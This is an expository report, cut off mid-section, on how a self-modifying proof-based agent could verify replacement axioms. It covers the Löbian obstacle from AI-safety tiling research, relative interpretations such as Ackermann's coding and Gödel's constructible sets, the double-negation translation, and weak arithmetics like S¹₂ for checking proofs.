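# Verifying a self-modifying agent's axioms by relative interpretation or by proving that a model exists

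## What must an agent check before it changes its own axioms?

A formal theory consists of axioms, written in a precise language, and rules for deriving further sentences from them. Some researchers in AI safety use formal theories to model a self-modifying agent, which is a program that can rewrite its own code, including the part that determines which sentences it accepts as true. If such an agent reasons by proof, it may have reason to change its axioms, for instance because other axioms would let it prove more, or prove the same things faster. Every later decision will then rest on the new axioms, so the agent needs a replacement rule, a test that a new version must pass before the agent installs it.

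The parent theory, T, consists of the axioms the agent uses before the change. The successor theory, S, consists of the axioms that the agent, or its replacement, would use afterwards. An agent would most often want S to include everything in T. In that case, a theorem that Kurt Gödel announced in 1930 rules out the obvious test, which is to prove in T that S is reliable.

### Proofs, numbers and machines

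A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom of T or follows from earlier entries by one of the rules. "T proves φ" means that some such list ends in φ, and T is consistent if no such list ends in a contradiction. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has a few axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. Induction says that whatever holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds of every number. Robinson arithmetic is roughly Peano arithmetic without induction, and it is so weak that it cannot prove that addition is associative (Cheng 2020, *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). ZFC, the set theory that mathematicians usually take as their foundation, is much stronger than both. From here on, T and S contain Robinson arithmetic and at least a little induction,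 and a program can list their axioms.

Gödel found a way to state facts about proofs as facts about numbers. He gave every formula, and every finite list of formulas, a code number. Arithmetic has a name for each number, its numeral (for 3, the symbol 0 with three "next number" marks), so it also has a name for each formula φ: the numeral of its code, written ⌜φ⌝. Checking whether list y is a proof in T of formula x takes only routine computation, and T has a formula Proof_T(x, y) that matches this check number for number. The provability predicate, Prov_T(x), is then "there is a y such that Proof_T(x, y)". It meets three conditions:

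- if T proves φ, then T proves Prov_T(⌜φ⌝);
- T proves that if an implication and its premise both have proofs, so does its conclusion;
- T proves that if φ has a proof, then so does Prov_T(⌜φ⌝).

Con(T), the sentence expressing that T is consistent, is simply ¬Prov_T(⌜0 ≠ 0⌝).

Two kinds of sentence about numbers matter for an agent. Suppose a program controls a water tank, and a computer can work out the program's state at step n by running it for n steps. A Σ1 sentence is a claim that some number passes a given mechanical check, such as "the pump starts at some step". A Π1 sentence is a claim that every number passes one, such as "the valve does not open at any step". If a Σ1 sentence is true, a long enough run confirms it, and one can turn the record of that run into a proof, even in Robinson arithmetic. Logicians call this Σ1-completeness. No finite run confirms a Π1 sentence, but a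 single counterexample refutes it. Many safety requirements are Π1 sentences about the program. They apply to the physical valve only as far as the agent has a correct, computable description of the plumbing. Con(T), the claim that no number is the code of a proof of 0 ≠ 0 in T, is also a Π1 sentence.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T does not prove Con(T). Gödel constructed a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, then by the first condition it would also prove Prov_T(⌜G⌝), which contradicts G, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove G. By the three conditions, T proves that Con(T) and G are equivalent, so it cannot prove Con(T) either.

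The result depends on how the consistency claim is written. Cheng cites a predicate due to Mostowski under which a list counts as a proof of x only if it is not also a proof of 0 ≠ 0. Under that definition, "nothing proves 0 ≠ 0" is trivially provable, but it is useless to an agent because it would hold even if T were inconsistent.

Löb's theorem generalises Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T proves Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A ("if A has a proof in T, then A") for some sentence A, then T already proves A. T therefore proves the implication only where it is redundant. To see why, suppose T proves the implication, and add ¬A to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that A has no proof in T. But a contradiction derived from T plus ¬A would give a proof of A in T, so the enlarged theory has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so T proves A.

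### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked what happens when an agent of this kind designs its own replacement. Their agent has a goal G and takes an action b only after proving in T that b leads to G, or at least changes nothing that matters. They call such agents "tiling" because each should be willing to build a close copy of itself, which builds another, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

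Building a successor is one more action, so the rule applies to it. The parent has to prove in T that building the successor leads to G, and it cannot do this by working out each thing the successor will do. MIRI's *New report*, a January 2015 announcement of a later paper on the subject, gives the reason: a parent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. So the parent has to argue in general terms, from the successor's code. By reading the code it can establish this much:

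if the successor takes b, then Prov_S(⌜b leads to G⌝).

What it needs is:

if the successor takes b, then b leads to G.

To get from one line to the other, the parent needs the principle that whatever S proves is true. T has no formula that expresses truth for all its own sentences, so the principle takes the form of a separate implication, Prov_S(⌜φ⌝) → φ, for each sentence φ. Logicians call this a reflection principle.

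In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares run into the same gap with a somewhat more practical design. An untrusted component, the suggester, proposes an action and a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a default, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the proof fails. An outside observer can see that the agent never does worse than the default, provided the theorems of T are true. To approve a successor with the same architecture, the agent would have to make that argument inside T.

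Real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, as MIRI acknowledges, but MIRI defends the proof-based agent as the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) observe that proof-based tiling met serious obstacles from Löb's theorem, and turn to agents that maximise expected utility. Still, Fallenstein and Soares think a self-improving system would probably use some form of formal logic whenever it wanted very high confidence in a property of a future version's source code.

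### The Löbian obstacle

If the successor's theory S keeps every axiom of the parent's theory T, and perhaps adds others, then a consistent T cannot prove that everything S proves is true.

1. Suppose T proves Prov_S(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ.
2. Take φ to be 0 ≠ 0. T refutes 0 ≠ 0, so T proves ¬Prov_S(⌜0 ≠ 0⌝), which is Con(S).
3. S contains T, so S proves Con(S) too. By Gödel's second theorem, S is inconsistent.
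4. "S is inconsistent" is then a true Σ1 sentence, so by Σ1-completeness T proves it.
5. T now proves both Con(S) and its negation, so T is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares give the argument for S = T. This report derives the version for a larger S from the second theorem and Σ1-completeness. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It prevents the agent from approving an improved version of itself, or even an exact copy, by this route.

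Adding the unprovable trust as an extra axiom makes the theory inconsistent when S = T, by the argument above. Löb's theorem shows some of what goes wrong. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the agent would be able to prove that every available action is at least as good as the default.

They also describe a failure that needs hardly any logic. An agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. It reasons that waiting is fine, because at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still be pressed later. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. In this one case the obstacle helps an agent that reasons in ZFC. Such an agent cannot prove its successor's reasoning sound, so it cannot approve the delay and presses the button.

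An agent can, however, trust a theory weaker than its own. Let T0 be ZFC, and let T1 be T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true. An agent using T1 can approve a successor that uses T0. But T1 proves Con(T0), which T0 cannot prove if it is consistent, so the successor has strictly fewer theorems than its parent. If T2, T3 and so on are built the same way, Fallenstein and Soares point out, an agent starting from T7 could rewrite itself this way only seven times.

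### How much the parent needs to know

The reflection principle is a strong requirement. A parent might need to know only that S is consistent, or that S's Π1 theorems are true, so that if S proves the valve never opens, it never does. Only a parent with the strictest requirements needs to know that every theorem of S is true.

A theory that contains Robinson arithmetic is consistent if and only if all its Π1 theorems are true. Suppose such a theory S proves that the valve never opens, but the valve in fact opens at step 4,000. Then "at some step the valve opens" is a true Σ1 sentence, so S also proves it, by Σ1-completeness, and is inconsistent. A consistent S therefore never proves falsely that the valve stays closed. Conversely, an inconsistent S proves every sentence, including false Π1 sentences. The valve argument assumes that the valve sentence is the same arithmetical sentence in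 S as in T, which takes some care to ensure when the two theories have different languages.

The truth of all S's theorems is a much stronger condition. Take Peano arithmetic and add, as an axiom, that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent then so is the result, because by the second theorem Peano arithmetic does not prove the opposite. Yet the added axiom is a false Σ1 sentence. Now connect the pump to a program that searches through all the proofs in Peano arithmetic and starts the pump at the first contradiction. The odd theory proves that at some step the pump starts, and it never will. An agent using this theory would be right every time it proved that something never happens, and it could wait forever for something it had proved would happen. (The pump is an illustration derived from Gödel's theorem; it does not come from the literature on agents.)

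How much the parent must check therefore depends on its goal. Fallenstein and Soares's example of a safety property is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". If the environment is computable, the claim that this holds for every ℓ is Π1, and by the valve argument the consistency of S is enough for the parent to rely on S's proof of it. Getting a button pressed at some time is a Σ1 goal, and the consistency of S is not enough for the parent to rely on S's proof that this will happen.

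Lowering the demand does not remove the obstacle, though. The five-line derivation used the reflection principle only for the sentence 0 ≠ 0 to obtain Con(S). If the successor's theory contains the parent's, a consistent parent cannot prove even that the successor's theory is consistent.

### Is proof the right thing to ask for?

A critic of the tiling work has objected that the problem comes from expecting a formal theory to establish that its own axioms are true, which no formal theory can do. Axioms are strings of symbols, and their truth depends on a fixed meaning for those symbols, a map from formulas to things in the agent's environment that lies outside the theory. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling will reason correctly from the rules it has and still be wrong about real games, and Löb's theorem isn't needed to explain the error. On this view, every agent that acts on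 its own proofs already assumes that its theory is sound under the intended meaning. It can make the same assumption about proofs in that theory from any other source, including its successor. The critic also rejects any definition of trust under which an agent cannot trust itself.

The tiling agent has to decide now whether to trust proofs that its successor will find later. If the parent already had a proof, it could check it line by line and accept the conclusion. The agent's action rule depends only on what T proves, so believing that T is sound because of what its axioms mean doesn't change the derivation if that belief stays outside T. If the agent adds the soundness of T as an axiom, it reasons in a stronger theory that proves T sound but does not prove itself sound, so the same problem arises for the stronger theory. (An axiom asserting the soundness of the enlarged theory, including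 that axiom itself, would make the theory inconsistent.) Restricting both agents to proofs in T does not help either, because the parent then needs a proof in T about T again.

This reply is correct about the agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff specified. The objection still partly holds against the specification itself, since a designer need not require a proof in T that the successor is sound. One of the critic's main opponents later conceded that he had been too stubborn about a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. But a designer who drops the requirement must replace it with something a program can check before the new axioms take effect.

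Mathematical logic offers two ways to check that a new set of axioms S is consistent. In relative interpretation, the agent translates the axioms of S into theorems of the theory T it already uses, so that any contradiction in S would produce a contradiction in T. The agent can also try to prove in T that some structure satisfies all the axioms of S. Such a proof would establish Con(S), the statement that S is consistent, outright, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this is impossible whenever S contains T.

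## What is a relative interpretation?

In a relative interpretation, the host theory, H, is the theory that proves the translated axioms of S. H may be the parent theory T or a weaker theory. Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson defined relative interpretation in *Undecidable Theories* (1953) to show that no program can decide what certain theories prove.

### The definition

Murwanashyaka (2021), in *Weak Essentially Undecidable Theories of Concatenation II*, restates the definition in a general form, of which this is the simplest case. A translation τ from the language of S to the language of H consists of:

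- a formula δ(x) of H, the domain formula, which picks out the objects of H that will stand in for the objects of S;
- for each relation symbol of S, a formula of H with the same number of free variables;
- for each function symbol of S, a formula of H with one extra variable for the function's value (a constant such as 0 counts as a function of no arguments).

These choices determine the translation φ^τ of every sentence φ of S. The connectives stay as they are, so (¬φ)^τ is ¬(φ^τ), (φ ∧ ψ)^τ is φ^τ ∧ ψ^τ, and likewise for "or" and "implies". Quantifiers shrink to the domain:

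- (∀x φ)^τ is ∀x (δ(x) → φ^τ);
- (∃x φ)^τ is ∃x (δ(x) ∧ φ^τ).

The translation τ is a relative interpretation of S in H if H proves φ^τ for every axiom φ of S. H must also prove that the domain contains at least one object, and that each function formula yields exactly one value in the domain whenever its arguments are in the domain.

Function symbols can be nested, as in x + next(y) = next(x + y), and the translator has to take such expressions apart first. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Interpretations*, a set of course notes based on the 1953 book, rewrites this axiom to say that if u is the number after y, v is x + u, w is x + y, and z is the number after w, then v = z. Each clause now contains at most one arithmetical symbol, so the translator can replace each symbol with its formula and restrict all six variables to the domain.

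The definition requires H to prove only the translated axioms of S, but H then proves the translated theorems too. *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (Joosten, 2018) describes how to translate a whole proof line by line. S and H use the same logic, so a correct step stays correct after translation, provided each free variable is assumed to lie in the domain. Adding H's proofs of the translated axioms at the start gives a complete proof in H. If S proved a contradiction φ ∧ ¬φ, H would therefore prove the contradiction φ^τ ∧ ¬φ^τ.

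We can also read the definition in terms of structures. In any structure that satisfies H, the objects that satisfy δ form a structure that satisfies S, with the symbols of S read by their formulas. H proves only the translated axioms, one at a time. It does not have to prove that any structure satisfying H exists, whereas an internal model-existence proof has to prove something of that kind.

The definition does not require φ^τ to mean the same thing as φ. If S proves that the valve never opens, H proves the translated sentence, which is about the objects in the domain. Whether that sentence is still about the valve depends on the translation.

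### Finite sets as binary numbers

In 1937 Wilhelm Ackermann found a way to treat whole numbers as finite sets. Here H is Peano arithmetic and S is finite set theory, which is ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) with the axiom of infinity replaced by its negation. Every number is in the domain, and equality translates as equality. The only other symbol is membership, and "x belongs to y" translates as "digit x of y is 1", where y is written in binary and its digits are counted from the right starting at 0.

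The number 13 is 1101 in binary, with 1s at positions 0, 2 and 3, so 13 codes the set {0, 2, 3}. These members also code sets. The number 0 has no 1s and codes the empty set, 1 codes {0}, 2 codes {1}, and 3 codes {0, 1}.

Pettigrew (2008), in *On interpretations of bounded arithmetic and bounded set theory*, writes the membership formula out: there are n < y and m < 2^x such that

y = 2^(x+1)·n + 2^x + m.

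Here n is the part of y to the left of digit x, and m is the part to the right. For x = 2 and y = 13 the equation holds with n = 1 and m = 1, since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1. For x = 1 it would have to be 13 = 4n + 2 + m with m equal to 0 or 1, and no n works, so 1 is not a member of 13. (Peano arithmetic has no symbol for powers of 2, but a formula using only addition and multiplication defines them.)

The axioms of finite set theory now become claims about binary digits.

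**Extensionality**, the axiom that sets with the same members are equal, becomes the claim that numbers with the same binary digits are equal. For example, the only number whose members are exactly 0, 2 and 3 is 1 + 4 + 8 = 13, and removing the member 0 gives a different number, 12.

**Pairing** requires a set whose only members are x and y. Its code is 2^x + 2^y, or 2^x if x and y are the same. The pair {2, 3} has code 4 + 8 = 12, and {2, 13} has code 4 + 8192 = 8196.

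**Union** requires a set of all the members of the members of y. The members of 13 are 0, 2 and 3, which code the empty set, {1} and {0, 1}. Together these contain 0 and 1, so the union of 13 is 3. In binary, we can compute this by writing 00, 10 and 11 under one another and putting a 1 in each column that contains a 1.

**Power set** holds too, though the numbers grow quickly. The subsets of {0, 2, 3} have the codes 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 13, so its power set has the code 2^0 + 2^1 + 2^4 + 2^5 + 2^8 + 2^9 + 2^12 + 2^13, or 13,107.

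These checks cover single cases, but an interpretation needs the general statements, which Peano arithmetic proves by induction. It also proves the translations of separation and replacement, each of which is an infinite family with one axiom per formula, because it has induction for every formula the translation can produce.

The axiom of infinity fails. It is the claim that some set contains the empty set and, along with each member x, also contains x ∪ {x}. In the coding, x ∪ {x} is x + 2^x, because x is smaller than 2^x and so digit x of x is 0. The set would therefore have to contain 0, 1, 3, 11, 2059 and so on. Suppose a number y coded such a set. All members of y are smaller than y, so y has a largest member x. But x + 2^x would also have to be a member, and it is larger than x. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves the translation of "there is no infinite set",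 as the interpretation requires.

Arithmetic can also be interpreted in finite set theory. In *On Interpretations of Arithmetic and Set Theory*, Kaye and Wong (2007) worked out when the translations in the two directions undo each other, and found errors in earlier accounts. For the translations to do so, the set theory needs one more axiom, that every set is contained in a transitive set (a set that contains all the members of its members). According to *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025), later work showed that this axiom cannot be left out.

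### How much arithmetic such codings need

An agent that doubts Peano arithmetic, or wants the check to assume as little as possible, may be able to use a weaker host theory. Pettigrew shows that Ackermann's coding works in a theory with exponentiation (the axiom that powers always exist) and induction only for formulas in which every quantifier has an explicit bound. The set theory it interprets is also weaker, with separation only for bounded formulas.

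The coding requires exponentiation, since even the set {x} has the code 2^x. Putting the empty set in braces repeatedly gives sets with the codes 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The sixth set still takes only a few symbols to write down, but its code is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits.

Chen (2026) avoids this growth in *On Weak Set Theories Interpreted in PA* by coding sets as diagrams. A diagram has finitely many numbered points, one of them marked as the root, and arrows that always run from a higher number to a lower one. The root stands for the set, and the points its arrows reach stand for the set's members. The set with the 19,729-digit code becomes a chain of seven points. Several diagrams can stand for the same set. For example, a root with one arrow to a point with no outgoing arrows represents {∅}, and so does a root with arrows to two such points. Chen therefore translates "equal" as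 "every member of each set matches a member of the other", where members are matched by comparing their own members in the same way.

With this coding, Robinson arithmetic interprets a set theory that has extensionality, pairing, union and separation for bounded formulas, among other axioms, but lacks power set. Adding power set requires a stronger arithmetic, with bounded induction and exponentiation. Nothing weaker is enough, because power set and a few basic set axioms interpret this arithmetic in turn. Peano arithmetic is the right theory for interpreting a set theory with foundation for every formula, meaning that if some set has a property, then some set has it while none of its members do. Foundation has the same role in set theory as induction has in arithmetic, and Chen shows that basic set theory with full foundation also interprets Peano arithmetic.

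More surprisingly, Robinson arithmetic also interprets set theory with an axiom of infinity, as long as the theory has no power set axiom. The failure of infinity above therefore comes from Ackermann's coding, in which a number's digits list the members of a set. Chen instead codes sets by expressions, and a single finite expression can stand for the set of all whole numbers. Chen's paper is recent and its proofs are terse, but its result on power set is consistent with Pettigrew's.

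### Restricting the quantifiers to constructible sets

The domain formula excludes nothing in Ackermann's coding, because every number stands for a set, but Kurt Gödel's 1938 interpretation depends on it almost entirely. The host is ZF, and the successor is ZF plus the axiom "every set is constructible", which logicians write as V = L. An agent might want this axiom because it settles questions that ZF leaves open, including the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis (the claim that every infinite set of real numbers has the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all reals).

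The constructible sets are built in stages indexed by the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Stage L_0 is empty. Stage L_(α+1) consists of the subsets of L_α that a formula can define using finitely many members of L_α as parameters, with its quantifiers ranging only over L_α. A limit stage is the union of all earlier stages. A set is constructible if it belongs to some stage, and L(x) is the formula expressing this.

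The translation leaves "equals" and "belongs to" unchanged and uses L(x), "x is constructible", as the domain formula, so ∀x φ becomes "for every constructible x, φ^L". Without this restriction on the quantifiers, V = L would translate to itself, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that V = L cannot be proved in ZF if ZF is consistent.

ZF has to prove each of its own axioms in restricted form. For pairing, suppose a and b appear by stage L_α. The formula "x = a or x = b" defines {a, b} as a subset of L_α, so the pair appears by the next stage. The translated power set axiom requires only a constructible set of all the constructible subsets of a. Each of these subsets appears at some stage, so replacement in the host theory gives a stage L_β that contains them all. The formula "x is a subset of a" then defines the required set over L_β.

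The translation of V = L is the claim that every constructible set still counts as constructible when one builds the stages using only constructible sets. ZF proves this because every ordinal is constructible and the restricted construction produces the same L_α at each stage.

Here S contains T, so T cannot prove Con(S) if T is consistent, and yet the interpretation exists. (The constructible sets are too many to form a set, so ZF has not proved that a set-sized model of its axioms exists.)

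This interpretation also leaves the truth of statements about whole numbers unchanged. In set theory the whole numbers are particular sets, all of them constructible, and addition and multiplication give the same results inside L as outside. So for any sentence φ that quantifies only over whole numbers, ZF proves that φ^L and φ are equivalent. If ZF plus V = L proves that the valve never opens, then ZF proves the translation of that statement, and therefore the statement itself. The same holds for a proof that the pump starts at some step. A sentence about all *sets* of whole numbers may not be equivalent to its translation, because L may lack some of those sets. For example, ZF proves the translation of "Every set of whole numbers is constructible" but, if consistent, does not prove the sentence itself.

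### Tuples, equality and parameters

Logicians usually use a looser definition than the simple one, allowing a tuple of objects of H to represent one object of S. For instance, to interpret the integers in the theory of the whole numbers, we can use the pair (a, b) to represent a − b. Both (3, 5) and (0, 2) then represent −2, so we translate equality of integers as the formula a + d = b + c, where (a, b) and (c, d) are the two pairs, rather than as equality of pairs.

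H must then prove that this formula behaves like equality. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, every object must count as equal to itself. If a counts as equal to b, then b must count as equal to a, and if b also counts as equal to c, then a must count as equal to c. Replacing an object with one that counts as equal must never change whether a translated relation holds. With the integers, (3, 5) and (0, 2) both stand for −2, and adding (1, 0) to them gives (4, 5) and (1, 2), which both stand for −1. Pettigrew also translates "equal" as another relation, "the same size", to interpret arithmetic in a weak set theory where any set stands for the number of its members.

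An interpretation in Peano arithmetic does not need to use pairs of numbers as objects or let distinct numbers count as equal. A single number can code a pair, and Joosten points out that a host theory with enough induction can restore true equality by keeping only the least object from each group that counts as equal. A weak host may be unable to prove that a least object exists, and then it matters whether an interpretation may redefine equality.

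The formulas may also contain parameters, which are objects that H does not single out by a definition. In Euclidean geometry, for example, one can do the arithmetic of the real numbers with the points of a line, but one must first choose two points to serve as 0 and 1, and the geometry does not single out any two points. H has to prove that suitable parameters exist and that the translated axioms hold for every suitable choice. Cheng (2019), in *Finding the Limit of Incompleteness I*, also mentions piecewise interpretations, which assemble the domain from several parts. For example, one could build the integers from the whole numbers and a second copy of the positive ones, which serves as the negatives.

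### Composing two interpretations

If σ interprets S in a theory M, and τ interprets M in H, then translating twice, from φ to φ^σ and then to (φ^σ)^τ, interprets S in H. For each axiom φ of S, M proves φ^σ from finitely many of its axioms. Applying τ to that proof gives a derivation of (φ^σ)^τ from the translations of those axioms. H proves each of these translations, so it also proves (φ^σ)^τ. The combined domain consists of the objects in τ's domain that satisfy the τ-translation of σ's domain formula.

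For example, John von Neumann represented each whole number as the set of all smaller ones, so that 0 is the empty set and the number after x is x ∪ {x}. This interprets Peano arithmetic in finite set theory. Ackermann's coding interprets finite set theory in Peano arithmetic, so applying it after von Neumann's interpretation gives an interpretation of Peano arithmetic in itself. The combined interpretation turns 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1, 3, 11 and 2059, the same numbers used to rule out an infinite set. The theorem 1 + 2 = 3 becomes a true statement about 1, 3 and 11 in which "plus" no longer means addition.

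So a round trip need not bring every object back to itself. Kaye and Wong construct one that does by using all sets as numbers, not only the von Neumann numbers. They assign each set the sum of 2^p over its members, where p is the number already assigned to the member, and use these numbers to define addition and multiplication on sets. The set {0, 2, 3} then represents 13 again. Logicians call two theories bi-interpretable when translations in both directions undo each other in this way and each theory proves that they do so for its own formulas.

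An agent that uses a very weak theory to confirm that interpretations compose faces a difficulty. The argument above combined H's proofs of several translated axioms into one long proof. To prove that the long proof exists, the weak theory must prove that the sizes of the shorter ones are bounded. Joosten notes that this takes a principle called collection (if each of finitely many things has a witness, some number bounds a witness for each), which very weak arithmetics lack. The solution is to include the bound in the definition. An interpretation is "smooth" if for every number x there is a y such that each axiom of S with a code up to x has a translation with a proof in H of size at most y. Even a weak theory can prove that smooth interpretations compose.

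### The double-negation translation

Some useful translations are not relative interpretations. Heyting arithmetic has the axioms of Peano arithmetic but uses intuitionistic logic. In this logic, proving "A or B" requires a proof of one of the two, proving "some x has property P" requires an example, and "A or not A" is not generally a theorem. An agent that reasons in Heyting arithmetic might want to move to Peano arithmetic.

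No translation that keeps "or" as "or" can turn every theorem of Peano arithmetic into a theorem of Heyting arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves "A or not A" for every sentence A, so Heyting arithmetic would have to prove "A^τ or not A^τ", where A^τ is the translation of A. Heyting arithmetic is known to prove at least one side of any "or" sentence it proves. A program could therefore search Heyting arithmetic's proofs until it found A^τ or ¬A^τ. The sentences A with provable translations would then form a consistent theory that extends Peano arithmetic and settles every arithmetical question. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out any such theory whose theorems a program can list.

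In 1933 Gödel, and independently Gerhard Gentzen, changed the logical words instead. Their translation, here φ^N, keeps equations, "not", "and", "implies" and "for all", and rewrites the other two:

- (A ∨ B)^N is ¬(¬A^N ∧ ¬B^N);
- (∃x A)^N is ¬∀x ¬A^N.

"A or not A" becomes ¬(¬A^N ∧ ¬¬A^N), the negation of a contradiction, which is provable in intuitionistic logic. Each induction axiom becomes another induction axiom. Every theorem of Peano arithmetic thus becomes a theorem of Heyting arithmetic. Since 0 ≠ 0 is unchanged, a contradiction in Peano arithmetic would yield one in Heyting arithmetic, just as a relative interpretation turns a contradiction in the interpreted theory into one in the interpreting theory.

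The double-negation translation counts as an interpretation under a looser definition. *Interpretations*, a page of teaching notes from the University of Birmingham, defines the most general kind of interpretation as any computable map on sentences that takes theorems to theorems and preserves the step from "A" and "A implies B" to "B".

The translation preserves the agent's safety requirement. "At no step does the valve open" uses only "for all" and a mechanical check that Heyting arithmetic can decide, so its translation is equivalent to the original. "At some step the pump starts" becomes "it is not the case that at every step the pump fails to start", which is a weaker claim intuitionistically. The translation alone yields only this weaker claim, but Harvey Friedman showed in 1978, by a further argument, that whenever Peano arithmetic proves an "at some step" sentence of this kind, Heyting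 arithmetic proves the same sentence.

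## How can a weaker theory check an interpretation?

If H interprets S, any contradiction in S yields a contradiction in H. The argument for this involves only finite lists of symbols, not infinite sets, structures or truth, so a weak theory of arithmetic that codes formulas and proofs as numbers is enough to carry it out. We call the theory used for this the checking theory, W. W proves the conditional Con(H) → Con(S), which logicians call relative consistency.

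### Translating one inference

A line in a proof may contain free variables. In S they range over everything S is about, but after translation they may range only over the domain that the formula δ picks out. Joosten therefore translates a line φ with free variables x and y as

δ(x) ∧ δ(y) → φ^τ.

A line without free variables simply becomes φ^τ.

Suppose a proof in S goes from φ(x) and ψ(y) to φ(x) ∧ ψ(y). The translated premises are δ(x) → φ^τ(x) and δ(y) → ψ^τ(y). H derives the translated conclusion in five steps:

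1. Assume δ(x) ∧ δ(y).
2. From δ(x) and the first premise, derive φ^τ(x).
3. From δ(y) and the second premise, derive ψ^τ(y).
4. Join the two results to get φ^τ(x) ∧ ψ^τ(y).
5. Drop the assumption and conclude δ(x) ∧ δ(y) → φ^τ(x) ∧ ψ^τ(y).

Every use of this rule in S turns into the same five steps with different formulas, so a program can translate the proof without searching. The extra assumptions don't make the lines much longer, since a formula cannot have more free variables than symbols.

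In some inferences, a variable that is free in the premises is not free in the conclusion. For example, if ψ has no free variables, S derives ψ from φ(x) and φ(x) → ψ. The translated premises give only δ(x) → ψ^τ, "if x is in the domain, then ψ^τ". The condition can be removed because H proves that the domain contains at least one object, which is why the definition of an interpretation requires that proof.

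Finally, the program inserts H's proof of each translated axiom, which completes the proof in H.

### How large the new proof can get

W has to prove that the new proof exists, meaning that some number codes it. Whether a weak theory can prove this depends on the size of the number.

The number of binary digits in the code of a list of symbols is roughly proportional to the list's length. Substitution lengthens lists more than any other operation. If a formula has 200 symbols and a term has 50, substituting the term for x could produce up to 10,000 symbols, since in the worst case nearly every symbol of the formula is an x. Substitution can therefore multiply lengths, while multiplying two numbers only adds their lengths, so no fixed combination of additions and multiplications can produce numbers large enough to code the result of every substitution.

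In 1986 the logician Samuel Buss introduced a theory called S¹₂ that has an extra function, "smash":

x # y = 2^(|x|·|y|),

where |x| is the number of binary digits of x. The length of x # y is |x|·|y| + 1, which is enough for substitution. S¹₂ also uses short numerals. The ordinary numeral for n has n "next number" marks, so its code is exponentially larger than n, whereas a numeral built by doubling and adding 1 is only about as long as n written in binary.

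Induction in S¹₂ is restricted in two ways. It applies only to formulas that mean, roughly, that some number of limited size passes a quick check, and each step goes from half of x, rounded down, to x. It therefore gets from 0 to 13 in four steps (0, 1, 3, 6, 13), while ordinary induction takes thirteen. Joosten explains that this is usually enough for reasoning about formulas, because a formula has no more parts than symbols, and its length is roughly the logarithm of its code.

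A program runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed polynomial p, it takes at most p(n) steps on any input of length n. Joosten, Mikec and Visser (2024) state Buss's theorem in *Feferman Interpretability*. If S¹₂ proves that for every x there is a y passing a quick check, then some polynomial-time program computes such a y from x, and S¹₂ proves that the program's answers pass the check. Conversely, for each polynomial-time program, S¹₂ proves that the program always gives an answer. Translating a proof line by line takes polynomial time. Computing 2^x does not, because the answer has x + 1 binary digits and x may be exponentially larger than its own length, so S¹₂ does not prove that 2^x always exists.

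Joosten bounds the size of the finished proof. Let x be the code of the proof in S and x^τ the code of its translation, and let y₀ be at least as large as the code of every inserted proof. The finished proof then has a code of at most

(x^τ)^|y₀|.

In terms of length, this bound allows for the worst case, where an inserted proof replaces every symbol of the translated proof. If the translated proof has 2,000 binary digits and no inserted proof has more than 500, the finished proof has at most about 1,000,000 digits. S¹₂ proves that numbers of this size exist, so it proves that the finished proof exists, provided it can also prove that a suitable y₀ exists.

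### Candidate checking theories

The table below lists several standard theories that an agent could use as W, from weakest to strongest. The third column describes the functions that each theory proves to have a value for every input, and the last column concerns collection, the principle needed to find y₀.

| Theory | Induction | Functions with a provable value everywhere | Proves Σ1-collection? |
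|---|---|---|---|
| S¹₂ | by halving, for quick checks | those computable in polynomial time | no |
| Elementary arithmetic | for formulas whose quantifiers all have bounds | those bounded by a fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2^(2^x) | no |
| Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) | for formulas without quantifiers | all primitive recursive functions | no |
| IΣ1 | for Σ1 formulas | all primitive recursive functions | yes |

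A primitive recursive function is one that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is known before they start. PRA has a symbol for every such function. IΣ1 has induction for more formulas, but Charles Parsons and Grigori Mints independently showed that it does not prove that any faster-growing function has a value for every input.

S¹₂ adds very little to what an agent must trust. Cheng lists the result that Robinson arithmetic interprets bounded induction together with the axiom that a function growing about as fast as smash is always defined. Together these imply all of S¹₂, so a contradiction in S¹₂ would yield one in Robinson arithmetic. Elementary arithmetic goes beyond this, since Robinson arithmetic does not interpret it.

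### When S has infinitely many axioms

If S has finitely many axioms, their conjunction is a single sentence, and the agent only has to check one proof in H of that sentence's translation. "H interprets S" then means that some number, which encodes a translation and a proof, passes a polynomial-time check. Joosten and colleagues note that the statement has this form, and S¹₂ proves every true sentence of this form. Once the agent has the proof in H, it therefore takes little extra work to prove in W that H interprets S.

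Peano arithmetic and ZFC have infinitely many axioms. Each translated axiom needs its own proof in H, so the agent can't be given a complete list of proofs. Instead, W has to prove a general statement about all the axioms, which can be written in several ways. Let Axiom_S(v) mean that v is an axiom of S. As before, Proof_H(φ, p) means that p is a proof of φ in H.

**Axioms interpretability** says that every axiom has a translation provable in H:

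∀v ∃p (Axiom_S(v) → Proof_H(v^τ, p)).

**Theorems interpretability** says the same of every theorem:

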